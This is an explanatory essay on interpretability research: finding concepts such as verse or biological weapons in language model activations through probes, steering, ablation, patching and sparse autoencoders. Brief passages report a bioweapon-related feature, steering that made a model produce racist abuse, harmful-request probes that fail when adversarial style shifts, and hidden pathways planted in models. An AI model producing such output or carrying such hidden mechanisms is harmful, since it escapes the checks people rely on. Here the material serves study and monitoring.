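# Finding concepts such as poetry or biological weapons inside an AI model, and what that would make possible

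## What would it mean to find a concept inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People write the training procedure, which then sets billions of unlabeled numbers inside the model. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers do. Much of the work is looking for concepts, meaning human categories such as "poetry" or "biological weapons", which may or may not match anything inside the model. If researchers could locate a concept inside a model, they might be able to explain why it wrote a particular line, detect when a conversation turns to something dangerous, or remove knowledge that the model would be safer without.

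### From a sentence to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To process an unfinished line such as "Roses are red, violets are", a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here the tokens might be "Roses", "are", "red", a comma, "violets" and "are". The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. It then keeps one vector at each token position and adds to it step by step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

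The stream passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. The two copies of "are" start with the same vector, apart from any position information, yet the first should lead to "red" and the second to "blue". Attention distinguishes them by adding information from the streams at "violets" and "red" to the stream at the second "are", which is the last position. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It contains neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has entries. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, and the block adds a combination of these numbers back to the stream. What a layer adds remains available to later layers, unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position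 into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "blue" should score highest.

Abstract concepts seem to form as text passes through a model's layers. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in short texts. The probes did little better than guessing when applied to the last token before any layer had run, but much better after any of the later layers. The poor early result is expected, because a final word or full stop on its own carries no information about ambition.

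### What the model computes and what it has learned

Llama-3-8B, one of the models in that experiment, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, so six tokens produce 6 × 32 × 4,096, or about 786,000, numbers in the residual stream alone. These numbers are activations, which the model computes as it processes a particular text and which change when the text changes. The activations at a single layer and token form an activation vector. The model computes its activations using about eight billion weights, which were fixed during training and stay the same for every text.

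Finding poetry in a model's activations means identifying the pattern that appears when the text it is processing has to do with poetry, while finding it in the weights means identifying the stored numbers that let the model recognise or write a sonnet. A model processing a tax form still has everything it learned about sonnets, though its activations may show none of it. Monitoring conversations requires finding the concept in the activations, but permanently deleting knowledge requires finding it in the weights, because erasing an activation pattern during one run leaves the weights able to produce it again in the next.

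### Concepts as directions

The usual working assumption is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that an activation vector has three entries and that the direction for "text in verse" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. One line of text produces the activation (2, 1, 3). To see how strongly verse is present, multiply the matching entries and add them up:

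2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

This is the dot product, and because the direction has length 1, it is also the projection of the activation onto the direction. A second text produces the activation (1, 5, −1), which gives 0.6 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.2. The second activation is longer than the first, but its component along the verse direction is close to zero.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions, and that an activation is a weighted sum of those directions, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The idea goes back to models that gave each word a single vector, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". It doesn't require every human category to have its own direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which cluster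 together because they score high on many directions at once, including furriness and pointy ears. Poetry could similarly be a region where short lines, rhyme and unusual diction tend to occur together, without a single direction of its own.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) also separates two claims within the hypothesis, that a model stores features as directions and that a dot product can read them back. A feature here is a unit of representation to which people attach a label, and the paper's example uses "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" is the direction (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so the two point partly the same way. A text with two units of cat and one of happy produces the activation (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the cat direction is 2.6, which is too high because happy contributes 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular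 to "happy", so its dot product with the activation is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct amount of cat. The best vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the vector the model uses to store it.

Researchers use directions both to detect a concept, with a probe, and to steer the model, by adding a steering vector to the activations during a run and watching how the output changes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The two have to change by different rules when the activations are described in new coordinates. The paper concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, and that evidence for one doesn't automatically support another. A linear representation can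 also use more than one direction. For example, some models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

Looking for a single neuron that represents a concept sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons for curves and for dogs' heads, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

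Superposition is one proposed explanation. A space of 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. The hypothesis is that models use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between the features. Each neuron would then take part in many features and seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things.

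Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was rarely present, it represented all five. Rarity helps because features then seldom occur together. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 on its own direction, 0.31 on each of its neighbours and −0.81 on the two directions farther off. The network can remove the false readings by subtracting a small amount from each reading and setting any negative result to zero. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present together, each gives a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them gives 0.62.

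Garg and colleagues calculate a general limit on how many features a layer could store this way. Suppose that a layer must store *m* features, that at most *k* of them are present at once, and that dot products must recover each one to within a small error. The number of dimensions then has to grow roughly with the square of *k*, but only with the logarithm of *m*. A layer could therefore store a very large number of concepts, as long as any one text used only a few of them. The proof shows that a layer has room for superposition, but whether trained models use it is still disputed.

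Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition, because they can arise for another reason. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one context, the model's average prediction error is about 0.8 on the usual logarithmic scale. If it responds to two contexts in the same way, the error falls to about 0.7. Training reduces error, so it would favour the neuron that responds to two contexts, even without superposition.

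### The senses of "poetry" and "biological weapons"

"Poetry" and "biological weapons" can each refer to several things, so anyone looking for either concept in a model first has to decide which one they mean.

| What one might be looking for | A text that has it | A text that could mislead the search |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry as a subject | A prose essay on Emily Dickinson | A Dickinson poem that never mentions poetry |
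| Text in verse | A poem in free verse | A shopping list, with its short lines |
| Rhyme and metre | An advertising jingle | A poem in free verse |
| An intention to write verse | "Write me a sonnet about rain" | "Who invented the sonnet?" |
| A mention of biological weapons | A thriller in which anthrax arrives by post | A review of the band Anthrax |
| A policy discussion of them | A report on the Biological Weapons Convention | A report on a nuclear treaty |
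| Technical know-how | A laboratory text that never uses the word "weapon" | A news story that names a pathogen and explains nothing |
| A user's intent to make one | An innocent-looking question, asked as part of a plan | The same question from a student |

In the last row, the two texts may be identical. Identical inputs produce identical activations, so no method that reads activations could tell the two users apart. Such a method can detect intent only to the extent that the conversation reveals it. Technical know-how poses a different problem, because a search for talk of weapons could miss it.

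Labels can blur these senses even when the finding is sound. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that they relate to the production of biological weapons. The passages that activate it most strongly include explanations of why terrorists might choose biological agents. Either "producing biological weapons" or "public discussion of bioterrorism" would be a fair description of such text. They also found that features often respond to both abstract discussion of a thing and concrete instances of it. For example, a feature for security flaws in software responded to essays about such flaws and to code that contained one. That breadth is useful for flagging anything related to a subject, but it makes it harder to block a weapon recipe while allowing a policy report.

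One remedy is to define the concept first. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote a definition of each concept, then had a language model produce pairs of sentences with the same structure, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while in the matching sentence a woman posts that she needs the followers to see something. A reader might find some ambition in the second sentence too. The definition determines what counts as ambition, and a probe trained on such pairs reflects that choice.

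### Four tests for a claimed location

Suppose someone claims to have found the direction, neuron or feature for poetry. It should respond to poetry (sensitivity) and to little else (specificity). Changing it should change what the model does (causal role). These properties should also hold on kinds of text that weren't used to find it (generality).

Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler parts, to find a feature for Arabic script. This feature was easy to check because a program can tell from the characters alone whether a text is in that script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature was therefore highly specific, but it was less sensitive. In the examples they looked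 at, it missed the Arabic prefix for "the" every time, and a different feature responded in just those places, so the concept was in the model but no single feature covered all of it.

Sensitivity is hard to measure for most concepts, because no program can determine whether a text contains them. Measuring it requires a representative sample of all the texts that contain the concept, and Templeton and colleagues say they had no rigorous way to get one. Instead, they varied the text to see where a feature stopped responding. One feature was active on a misspelled variable in Python code and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it wasn't detecting typing errors in general. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, where nothing is misspelled, so they interpreted it as a feature for errors in code.

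Philosophers call a harder version of this difficulty the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies to neural networks. Suppose a horse in bad light triggers the same internal state as a dog. The state could mean "dog", in which case it is mistaken this time, or "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case it is correct. Similarly, if a supposed poetry direction responds to song lyrics, it could mean "poetry" and be mistaken about the lyrics, or it could mean "poetry or song lyrics". One influential answer is to examine how the rest of the system uses the state. If later layers treat the lyrics as verse and go on to produce a rhyme, that counts in favour of the broader meaning.

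A more basic reason to want evidence of a causal role is that activations can carry information that the model never uses. Harding's 2023 paper *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, therefore includes use among its three criteria for representation. The activations must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information in performing its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the thing. The code-error feature meets the second criterion well. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on correct code, the model wrote an error message. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

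Steering a model successfully along a direction doesn't prove that the direction has the right label. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, looked for a direction in the small model GPT-2 that separates singular from plural subjects. In their training data, nearly all the singular subjects were in simple phrases and nearly all the plural ones were in complicated phrases. The simplest method, which takes the difference between the two groups' average activations, gave a direction that was right 93.3% of the time on similar data. On data where complexity and number were unrelated, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet changing the activations along that direction still made the model favour the wrong verb form, on average.

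Karlekar and colleagues found a milder case of the same failure with harmful requests. In training, 95% of the harmful requests were written in an adversarial style, such as role-play, while 95% of the harmless ones were plain. A probe on the model Gemma-2B scored 94.5% on data with the same mixture, 70.8% when style and harm were unrelated, and 46.5% when the pairing was reversed. A detector of style alone would have scored 95%, 50% and 5%, so the probe was responding partly to style and partly to harm. The researchers see two possible causes for such failures. A direction may represent something that merely accompanied the concept in training, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts. When they fitted a direction common to both styles, its scores fell much less as the pairing changed, from 91.0% to 86.8% and 81.5%, but this method requires someone to identify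 the relevant contexts and label them in the training data.

A direction that passes every test on short, isolated prompts may mean something else later in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day", and after a few exchanges the false answers lay further along the "true" direction than the true ones did. The direction may have tracked only which answer was expected, so they fitted a new one that also worked on opposite day. The new direction kept separating true from false answers to general science questions, but over a long conversation about whether the model was conscious, the true and false answers to questions on that topic swapped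 places along it. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports an internal structure that predicts how a model will classify incoherent sentences. It reasonably makes the name "concept" depend on whether the structure carries over to new rule systems, domains and models and plays a causal part in the model's judgments.

### Knowing about a thing, being able to do it, and doing it

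Even if a location passed all four tests, we still wouldn't know what the model does with the concept. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A model needs some representation of lying to write good detective fiction or to warn its users about fraud.

The same is true of poetry and biological weapons. A model may be able to tell a sonnet from a limerick without being able to write a passable sonnet, and a model that can write excellent sonnets mostly writes other things. The differences between recognising a subject, being able to help with it and actually helping are larger for biological weapons. A model can learn to recognise the subject from a broad range of text, but it would need detailed and correct technical knowledge to give someone real help. Only tests of its answers can establish whether it has that knowledge.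 Whether it gives that help when asked depends on its training and on the request.

An active danger concept may be a sign that the model is behaving well, since a model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply was a general one for harmful content, active on texts about drugs, violence and abuse. In a steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its highest natural value. The model produced racist abuse, interrupted by passages in which it condemned itself. The experiment showed that the feature could cause such output at an extreme setting, but not that the model would write it in ordinary use.

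## How can researchers find a concept they can already name?

To find verse inside a model, researchers can run examples of verse and comparable prose through it, then look for a direction that separates the two sets of activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this with image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They defined a concept such as "striped" by a set of pictures, sometimes only 30, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish those pictures' activations from those of random pictures. They called the resulting direction a concept activation vector. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected any concept whose influence on the output wasn't consistent. Work on language models follows much the same steps.

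### Writing texts with and without the concept

The two sets of texts, together called a contrast set, should differ in the concept and as little else as possible. If all the poems are about love and all the prose is about tax, the direction may separate love from tax. A better pair would be a short poem about a storm and a prose paraphrase of that poem.

Abdelwahab and colleagues needed thousands of matched texts for each of their probes, such as the one for ambition. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, using short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as templates. GPT-4o didn't always include or leave out the concept as instructed, so they had it label every text again and kept a pair only if the two labels differed. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

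Even when examples have the same structure, obvious words can still reveal the concept. For *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, spread over 25 topics, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. The researchers subtracted the average activation over all 23 emotions, rather than using neutral stories as a baseline, so each direction represents what distinguishes one emotion from the others.

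Researchers can also instruct the model to think about the concept. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) told models to think about a concept, such as making threats, while revising an example, and recorded the activations as the models wrote. Detection was more accurate than when they only fed in the examples. However, the resulting direction may partly represent following an instruction, which would make it less useful on texts where the concept appears unprompted.

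### Choosing where to look and fitting a direction

The model processes each text, and the researchers save the activation vector at one layer and token, or an average over several tokens. They rarely know the best place in advance, so they often fit a direction at every layer and compare the results on texts they set aside. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that, for texts of one to three sentences, the average over all tokens worked better than the last token at most layers. Results also depend on which part of the layer the activations come from. Rozenfeld and colleagues detected 95.5% of true cases on average from the outputs of attention blocks, but 82.3% from the outputs of MLPs.

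The simplest way to fit a direction is the difference of means:

*d* = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Suppose that a model's activations have three entries, and that they average (2, 1, 0) for verse and (0, 1, 1) for prose. Then *d* = (2, 0, −1). The middle entry has the same average in both sets, so it plays no part. A text's score is the dot product of its activation with *d*. Average verse scores 4 and average prose scores −1, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 1.5. A new poem with the activation (1.8, 0.9, 0.2) scores

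2 × 1.8 + 0 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 3.4

and the probe correctly classifies it as verse. But a prose essay about poetry, with the activation (1.2, 1, 0.6), scores 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so the probe classifies the essay as verse too.

The probe makes this mistake because the contrast set contained no prose about poetry, so the direction mixes poetry as a subject with verse as a form. If the researchers replace half of the prose with essays about poetry, whose activations average (1.2, 1, 0.6), the prose average becomes (0.6, 1, 0.8) and the direction becomes (1.4, 0, −0.8). The midpoint threshold happens to stay at 1.5. The poem now scores 2.36 and the essay 1.2, so the probe classifies both correctly.

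Logistic regression, the other common method, gives each text a probability of containing the concept:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the direction and *b* is a number that sets the threshold. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a total penalty. Each text with the concept adds −log *p* to the penalty and each text without it adds −log(1 − *p*), so confident mistakes add the most. The result is a linear probe, which needs only one dot product per activation, little enough computation for companies to run it in deployed products.

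Difference of means and logistic regression can give very different directions. Suppose that translating a sentence from English into Chinese adds (3, 1) to its activation, and that sentences within each language vary widely in the first entry but hardly at all in the second. The difference of means is close to (3, 1). Logistic regression relies almost entirely on the second entry, because that entry separates the languages cleanly. Adding the logistic regression direction to an English sentence's activation would therefore produce only a small part of the change that translation makes.

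Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a similar case to show that a direction that is good for detecting a concept may not be good for producing it. But in their own experiment, which steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, directions from linear and logistic regression gave better translations than the difference of means. They call the link between detection and steering a fundamental open question.

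### What a high score leaves open

Researchers test the probe on texts they didn't use to train it. Even a high score may not reflect what the model represents, because the probe may have learned the task on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence to one of 45 grammatical categories. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random category that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only learn these random categories by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on the real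 task is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents grammar.

The control task also changed how the layers compared. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but the gap between the real and control scores was larger on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

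*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language by giving each word a fixed category, and may therefore be rather trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that scores on control tasks dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. A control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

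Ambition is a property of whole sentences, so assigning a random label to each word wouldn't work. Abdelwahab and colleagues instead shuffled the labels of their training texts, and accuracy on correctly labelled test texts fell to about 50%. This check is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, because a probe that had memorised every shuffled label would also score about 50% on those test texts. Their other check, compressing the activations of Llama-3-8B from 4,096 numbers to 80, is more convincing because it leaves a probe much less room to memorise. At the last layer, the ambition probe still scored 88%, compared with 92% before compression.

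A probe that memorises nothing can still pick up a quirk of the data, as the worked example did. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the training pictures contained suits and ties. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that a detector trained on a hate speech dataset will flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. A probe can also rely on vocabulary alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged each text's token vectors before the first layer had run, when the vectors identify the words but not how they fit together. A probe on these averages still detected ambition with 87% accuracy. For verse, a demanding test set would include unrhymed poems, shopping lists and essays about poetry, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting only rhyme, line length or subject.

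### Changing the activations

Researchers usually check whether a model uses a direction by steering, ablation or activation patching.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction *d* to an activation *h*, giving *h* + *εd*. A positive *ε* strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. If adding the verse direction turns a weather report into stanzas, the direction can affect the form of the output, though it may do so only at strengths that never occur naturally. Moving in a straight line can also produce activations that the model normally wouldn't. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the circle, where there are no days. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with paths that follow the curve.

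The size of a steering effect is hard to interpret. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering toward happiness shifted the measured emotion by 16 in one model and by 7,591 in another at similar strengths. Much of the difference came from how unevenly each model's activations spread across directions, and had little to do with how strongly it represented happiness. A real effect can also look weak if the model corrects itself. McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B could do this after they steered it off topic, for example toward body positions while it was answering a maths question.

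Ablation removes a direction from an activation. The poem in the worked example had the activation (1.8, 0.9, 0.2) and a score of 3.4. Dividing the score by *d* · *d*, which is 5, gives 0.68, and subtracting 0.68 × (2, 0, −1) leaves (0.44, 0.9, 0.88), which scores 0. If the model then continued the poem in prose, that would suggest it had been using the direction. But verse averages 4 and prose −1, so a score of 0 looks like prose, and ablation may have given the model false information instead of removing information. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the direction, because other features can carry the same information and later layers can compensate for the loss.

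Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose that a model receives the prompts "Write a sonnet about rain" and "Write a report about rain". Researchers save an activation vector from the sonnet run, then run the report prompt again with that vector in place of its own at the same layer and position. If the probability that the model starts in verse is 80% for the sonnet prompt, 10% for the report prompt and 45% after patching, the patch has recovered half of the difference:

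(45 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.5

Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the relevant information is. Because each patch needs its own run, researchers often use a faster approximation to find candidates and then patch only those, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Patching can mislead, so the same book-length survey goes too far in describing it as a basis for definitive causal claims. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how patching can create activations that a model would never produce. Suppose that natural activations are never more than 1 unit from the origin. A patch that combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units away. They found that several common methods, including adding a difference of means, also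 moved activations away from their natural range in real models. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary text and produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways had no effect on the models' behavior on any of the test prompts. By switching the pathways off, they found which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on the pathways. One method searches for the direction that most reliably changes the model's answer, such as from "he" to "she". With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of this method's successes came mainly through the pathway. Two standard measures of how far an activation had moved from natural ones were worse than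 chance at identifying these cases.

Such failures seem to be rarer in models that haven't been tampered with. Among successful interventions on the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% depended on individual neurons being unusually active. Checking neurons individually can miss unusual combinations of normal activity. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on singular and plural verbs depended on unusual activity when Liu and Chen made the search avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

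A useful safeguard is to make an equally large change somewhere else. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions barely changed the direction of the activations and kept their lengths within about 10% of the originals. Interventions at other positions changed the activations by a similar amount but didn't have the same effect. Given Liu and Chen's results, this comparison between positions is better evidence than the small size of the change.

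### Tests on many concepts

In February 2026, *Science* published the broadest test of concept vectors, by Beaglehole and colleagues. They looked for 512 concepts, which MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* groups into fears (such as of buttons), moods, experts, personas and preferences for places (such as Boston). To find a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", they used about 100 prompts related to it and 100 unrelated ones. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

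The recursive feature machine fits a nonlinear classifier to the activations at each layer. It then finds the directions in which a small change to an activation would alter the classifier's output most, refits the classifier with more weight on those directions, and repeats. The most influential direction becomes the layer's concept vector. Researchers steer a model by adding these vectors at nearly every layer. With a vector for poetic style, Llama-3.1-8B answered ordinary questions in short stanzas with occasional rhymes, such as "pain" and "strain".

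Detection accuracy depended more on reading the activations than on the choice of classifier. On HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting made-up answers, the recursive feature machine reached 93.8% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, and logistic regression reached 93.5% when the researchers also combined its results across layers. Asking Llama directly gave 60.0%, and asking GPT-4o gave 65.2%.

The success of steering depended heavily on small choices, such as which token the activations came from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, repeated the test of 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B. Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and they compared activations taken from different ones. They could steer the model toward about 10% of the fears and 99% of the moods when they used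 the same token as the original method, and toward about 75% of the fears and 73% of the moods when they used the token two places earlier.

Across all 512 concepts, steering succeeded 49.3% of the time with the original choice of token. Choosing the token at each layer that attended most to the instruction containing the concept raised this to 78.2%, and further changes raised it to about 95%. Hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer were therefore in the model, so failed steering doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

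Concept vectors and probes also have to work on longer texts, where a concept comes and goes. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories for each of their four concepts. Each story had 32 sentences, only two of which contained the concept. When the ambition probe used only the latest token, its output, averaged over the 50 stories, was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below 0.5 elsewhere. Using a running average of all tokens so far had worked well on short texts, but here the rest of the story obscured the concept. The averages over the 50 stories show that the probe tracks ambition in general, but not how often it is wrong in a single story.

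Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested four models with between 8 and 31 billion weights on real sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled the sentences for environmental, social and governance content. On the same 500 test sentences per topic, a linear probe was more accurate than both the recursive feature machine's top concept vector and the model's own yes-or-no answer, for every model and topic. On average, the probe beat the concept vector by 4.3 percentage points and the model's answer by 6.1.

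The comparison was somewhat uneven because Hazenoot and colleagues trained a second classifier to combine the linear probe's results from different layers, but averaged the results for the concept vectors. Beaglehole and colleagues had trained a second classifier for their concept vectors. Across seven versions of the prompt surrounding each sentence, accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points for the concept vectors and by 3 to 5 for the linear probe.

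Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether a score reflects how much of a text is about a concept. They built ten-sentence paragraphs with varying numbers of relevant sentences and compared the scores with those numbers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the scores put the paragraphs in perfect order, was 0.82 to 0.93 for a linear probe that averaged over tokens and 0.41 to 0.83 for the concept vectors.

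For governance, a much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs was nearly as accurate as the best linear probe (85.6% compared with 86.4%). The probe led by more on environmental content (6.8 points) and social content (5.7 points). Without this comparison, researchers could have mistaken the probe's governance score for evidence of an abstract concept.

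## How can they find concepts that nobody has named in advance?

A probe can only find a concept that someone thought to write examples of, and people can guess wrong about which concepts a model uses. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute over a model trained on the board game Othello. The model represented whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, although researchers had first assumed it would represent the piece as black or white. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that produced the Arabic-script feature, nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. An SAE learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and people work out afterwards what the features mean.

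### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first save activation vectors from one layer while the model processes a large body of text. The SAE handles each vector *x* in two steps. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the vector that reads feature *i*, and a negative *b*ᵢ works as a threshold. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The decoder then builds a reconstruction *r* by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a fixed vector *c*:

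*r* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all these vectors and thresholds to reduce the average loss:

loss = |*x* − *r*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the lengths |*d*ᵢ| in the penalty, training could reduce it by making every strength smaller and every direction longer, which would leave just as many features active.

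The penalty matters because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features: verse (1, 0), rain (0, 1) and tax (−0.6, −0.8). The activation (3, 0.2) equals 3 units of verse plus 0.2 of rain. It also equals 6 units of verse plus 4.2 of rain and 5 of tax. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if λ is 1, the loss is 3.2 for the first and 15.2 for the second.

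Using only 2.5 units of verse lowers the loss further. The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), so the squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29, and the penalty of 2.5 brings the loss to 2.79. An encoder that reads along the same three directions with thresholds of −0.5 gives this answer. Verse gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, while rain gets −0.3 and tax gets −2.46, which ReLU sets to zero. The SAE has dropped the small amount of rain and understated the verse. Templeton and colleagues believe that this understatement, called shrinkage, significantly harms SAEs.

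Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't extract from its activations, whereas an SAE's encoder works much like one of the model's own MLP layers.

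### Labelling the features

Training produces features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Because there are millions of features, researchers leave most of this work to a language model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The language model reads some of the passages and writes a description of the feature, then uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score.

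Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the labels of four features with simple meanings fitted the text that activated them. It graded about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations fitted the labels very well, and weaker ones fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges and monuments.

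A good grade on this scale is weak evidence of sensitivity, because the grading leaves out passages that the feature missed. Neither method measures how the feature affects the model's output. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that averages over a whole dictionary can also mislead. If every feature counts equally, a dictionary can score well even though its most frequently active features make little sense. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labelled as discussion of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

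### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, so an SAE can reduce an activation to a fairly short list of features. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the list may leave out up to 35%.

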